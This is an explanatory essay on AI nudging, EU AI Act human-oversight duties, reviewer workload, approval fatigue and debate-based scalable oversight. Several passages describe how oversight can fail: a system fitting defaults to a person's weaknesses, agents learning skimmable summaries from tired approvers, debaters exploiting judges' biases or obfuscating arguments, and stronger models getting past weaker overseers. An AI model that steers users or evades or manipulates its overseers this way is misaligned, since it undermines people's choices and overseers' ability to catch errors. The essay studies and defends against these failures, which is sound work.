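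A designer who tested a default on these models would therefore have overestimated its effect on people. The models are old by late 2026 standards, though *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites other work from that year to support the same conclusion. The result also matters when an AI agent chooses on someone's behalf. Accepting the default worked well in this game because the default was usually a good basket, but an agent equally ready to accept a seller's default could spend its user's money badly.

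### Helping people or steering them

The same calculation that helps a person can also be used against her interests. Callaway and colleagues list three goals that a designer could enter in the third step of their method. The program can maximise the quality of her choice minus her effort (as in their experiment), the quality of her choice alone, or the probability that she picks a particular option. Their examples of the third goal are recycling and organ donation, but a shop could enter its most profitable product. The program would then make the facts that favour that product easy to see and leave the rest behind more clicks, without showing anything false.

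*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects to this way of designing AI even when the designer means well. Departing from a default takes time and attention, which is a real burden for people short of both, even if they remain free to choose otherwise, as defenders of nudges say. The paper argues that AI should ask questions that help people think for themselves instead of guiding them towards an answer someone else has chosen.

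Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths reply that their method makes nudging more transparent, because the designer has to write the goal down. Users could then see the goal and even choose how the system nudges them. The designer could also aim to make decisions easier without systematically changing them. Defenders can add that every screen has to show something first, so leaving the order unplanned doesn't make it neutral.

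The reply about openness is valid but limited, because a goal that exists in a company's code is visible only to the company. Some order is necessary, but that doesn't justify fitting the order to one person's weaknesses. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) concludes that nobody can judge the welfare effect of nudges without considering the context. In the experiments with gambles and baskets, the right goal was clear because the points were worth money. Elsewhere, a system would have to infer what a person wants from choices she made with limited attention, and it could steer her efficiently towards something she doesn't want.

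People can also reason about why they are being nudged. *Nudges for Thinkers* criticises nudge theory for treating people as lazy and largely unaware of why they act. A shopper who notices that a site always highlights the same brand may conclude that the site profits from it and look elsewhere. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths admit that their model leaves out this sort of reasoning, which gives people some protection, but only against nudges they notice.

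Teaching is less open to this objection because the person can examine the strategy and reject it. But a user who has learned to check the final costs first is harder to steer later, so a company that expects its interests to conflict with hers may prefer to keep nudging. If it does, it could at least let her see and change the goal that the system maximises. A busy user will probably keep the default setting, though, so the company's choice would still decide most of what happens.

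## Whether one person can oversee many AI decisions

A user who keeps a default setting mostly affects herself, but an overseer may be responsible for thousands of decisions about other people. European law will soon require many organisations to have an overseer. How well she protects those people depends largely on how many decisions she receives and how long each takes to check.

### What European law requires

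Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Examples of such systems on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias (Article 14, reproduced by activeMind.legal). Organisations that use the systems must ensure that their overseers are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

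These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in preparations by national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly.

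Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee or set a minimum time for a review. It specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that by focusing on suppliers, the Act neglects how design and working conditions cause over-reliance.

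### Reviewers and minutes

The number of people needed is

reviewers = (decisions per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review) ÷ working minutes per hour

Suppose a system makes 600 decisions an hour, a proper review takes 5 minutes, and a reviewer can work for 50 minutes of each hour (invented figures). Reviewing every decision would take 60 people, or 120 if two must check each one separately. One person can properly review 10 decisions an hour, or 1.7% of the total. If she has to approve all 600, she has five seconds for each.

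*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with methods that skipped some answers, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on mistakes they expected the AI to make.

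### When output doubles

Software companies show what happens when the volume of work rises and people still have to review it. Programmers propose changes to a product as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

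| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times. By these figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. One would expect this if reviewers had little careful attention to spare, although a reviewer can also read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

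The share of changes that someone later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviewers may therefore have been right to skip some checks, as the accountant was when her AI rarely made mistakes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures of code quality miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, whose developers chose when to start using AI.

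*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Among people who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so part of the difference comes from who they are and how they work.

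### Losing the skill to oversee

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also make oversight harder in other ways. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current designs hinder oversight and gradually wear down the people who do it. The user of an agent is usually also its overseer, so she has to judge whether each step is safe while pursuing her own goal. To do this, she relies on long logs that appear faster than she can read them. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and after enough harmless requests she stops reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

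The second part of their case goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators of an automated plant get little practice at running it, yet have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues think the same will happen to people who oversee AI agents. They also describe a feedback loop similar to the one with raters who reward polish, except that the people giving approval are also supposed to stop the agent when it goes wrong. An agent trained on tired users' approvals learns to write summaries that are easy to skim, which gives the next user even less reason to look closely.

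The evidence for lost skill is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment and rely on research about automation, developers' accounts of their work and studies of people who write or code with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured skill more directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Before Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations done without AI. The drop is large, but something else may have changed in the same months, such as the doctors' workload. The doctors were also using AI to do a task rather than overseeing it, so the study doesn't show that overseeing AI makes people lose skill. Some of the statistics tutors in Faas and colleagues' three-month study even said that reading the assistant's conversations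 taught them something about helping students.

People might also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for anyone to get used to them. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be difficult, but they don't show that the loss is permanent. A clinic could test whether it is by having doctors work without AI for a while and measuring whether their detection rate recovers.

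The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose include regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors to test whether an overseer is still paying attention. These take time from reviewing. If the 60 reviewers spent one day in five doing the task themselves, the organisation would need 75. Measuring a reviewer's detection rate with planted errors is also slow. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, and at one planted error per 50 cases she would have to review 1,000 cases for even that estimate.

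### Spending attention where mistakes matter

Since nobody can review everything properly, someone has to decide what to leave out. The accountant's checking model gives a way to do this when the overseer's time is fixed. Suppose that an agent takes 100 actions an hour, 5% of each kind are wrong, and she has 50 minutes. Her chance of missing an error after t minutes is again exp(−t/2). She should divide her time so that one more minute would prevent the same loss wherever she spent it, and skip any kind of action where even the first minute would prevent less. (The figures are invented.)

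| Actions per hour | Loss from a missed error | Equal time for all | Time by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 file edits, easily undone | €5 | 0.5 minutes each | none |
| 8 emails to customers | €100 | 0.5 minutes each | 3.4 minutes each |
| 2 permanent deletions | €5,000 | 0.5 minutes each | 11.3 minutes each |
| Average loss per hour | | €438 | €31 |

The same person with the same skill prevents far more harm when she ignores 90% of the actions. Making actions reversible also helps. If the system kept deleted files for a month, so that a wrong deletion cost only €100 to repair, she could reach the same average loss in 34 minutes instead of 50. Adding a recycle bin may therefore improve safety more than hiring another reviewer, provided that somebody notices wrong deletions within the month.

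Mitchell and colleagues recommend two mechanisms that work this way. One limits what the agent may do without approval, and the other makes it wait for explicit verification before a consequential step. The overseer is in the loop for the deletions and on the loop for everything else. Because the agent asks rarely, a request is also more likely to get her attention. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing its changes, so that she can judge related actions together instead of approving them one by one.

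All of this depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the system labels one deletion an hour as an ordinary edit, nobody reviews it, and the average loss rises by €250 an hour. Increasingly, an AI does the sorting. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% of developers used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between whole pull requests. An overseer who relies on such a tool should also check a random sample of the actions it marks to be skipped. If she checks 300 of them and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, as long as she can recognise an error. But the sample only measures how common errors are, and she can't stop errors in the actions she didn't check.

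### Oversight as a job for several people

Sampling is one reason Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on a particular patient. In systemic oversight, a developer looks at results from many patients and retrains the system if its accuracy is falling. A compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties, and can order changes. The physicians with the failing heart-sound AI couldn't tell from their disagreements with it whether they or the AI had got worse. Someone who compared the AI's last ten answers with confirmed diagnoses would have seen that all ten were wrong. Such a person can find a pattern of errors without reading every case, but usually only after the errors have harmed some patients.

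For each layer, Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers get the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and whether they have the authority, skill and time to act on it. They turned these questions into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave a problem to the other. The exercise shows that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but it does not show that using the template reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact, in which case the limits must be set before the system starts.

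Even a good plan for oversight needs reviewers who want to do the work. After two months, the tutors in Faas and colleagues' study found their reviews repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then made six changes. They let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback, and they updated the assistant once based on the tutors' feedback. Nearly all the tutors then rated their sense of mastery higher, and they liked choosing what to read and discussing it with colleagues. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, because they couldn't trace a correction to the assistant's later behaviour. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this.

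The study was small and measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. The tutors used the filter to find the most stimulating conversations, and some of the people who checked test answers preferred answers that were enjoyable to mark, but the most interesting cases may not be the ones where an error would do the most harm. An employer could assign the high-stakes cases and let reviewers choose among the rest.

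### AIs that argue before a judge

Better allocation doesn't help with a case that the overseer couldn't judge even if she had all day. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to make difficult cases easier for her to check. They start from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. In computer science, NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check.

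Many questions have no known short proof. To show that White can force a win in a chess position, one has to show that White has a good move, that for every Black reply White has another good move, and so on. The number of positions to examine grows exponentially. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges. In the chess case, the debater who claims that White can win plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge sees who wins. Of the roughly 10²⁴ continuations in Simon's chess example, a judge would follow only one, 16 moves long. If both debaters play perfectly, the result of that line correctly shows whether White can force a win.

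"AI Safety via Debate" showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could correctly decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

A specific criticism can help an overseer check a large piece of work by reading only a small part of it. For example, an agent might claim that its 10,000 lines of code are safe, and a second AI might reply that line 412 skips the password check. The overseer can check this criticism by reading line 412 and a few lines around it. If the critic earns a reward only when she agrees with it, and the agent earns one only when she doesn't, each has an incentive to show her the other's mistakes.

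The proof assumes that debaters can always find the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't say where. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the rules so that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. Their proof applies only if tiny changes in the estimated probabilities of the smaller claims supporting an answer wouldn't change the answer, which may not be true for messy real questions.

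Debate also assumes that the judge decides correctly at the end. Human judges have predictable weaknesses, and debaters who train to win will learn to use them. Suppose the arguments in a debate, weighed fairly, would lead a judge to odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the truth. If the false side has found a style that multiplies its odds by 4, she ends at 3 to 4 and will usually pick the wrong side. Random mistakes would average out over many debates, but training makes this one worse. The honest side may point out the trick, which helps if she can recognise it once she is told, but helps less if she finds one side more pleasant to agree with.

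In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge instead of a person. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The system marked genuine quotations from the story, so judges could easily trust that part of each argument. They may have no comparable evidence when the dispute is about whether an agent's plan is wise.

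In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested judges with strong opinions. The judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to one AI adviser or to two that argued opposite sides. Debate made them 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate, depending on the topic. On COVID-19, the gain was up to 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 for sceptics, whose prior beliefs favoured the wrong answers. The advisers argued sides the researchers had assigned, and had not been trained to exploit these particular judges.

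A stronger AI could also overwhelm a weaker overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) had language models of different abilities play four games between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a gap at which the weaker of two chess players expects to score about one point in eleven games. They assumed a chain of overseers in which each one supervises a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was 52% for debate, 14% for a game of hidden identities, 10% for finding a back door in code and 9% for a war game. Even debate would fail almost half the time, so it can't be the only safeguard.

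A simpler arrangement is a single AI critic. In *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained for this purpose caught more errors in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported problems that weren't there. People who worked with a critic caught about as many errors as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. They contributed mostly by rejecting bad criticism, which a person can do without being able to find the errors herself.

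None of these methods removes the limit on her time. If she needs 15 minutes to follow a debate and works 50 minutes of each hour, she can judge about three debates an hour. She might have time for a debate about each of the agent's two permanent deletions, but not about each of its 90 file edits.
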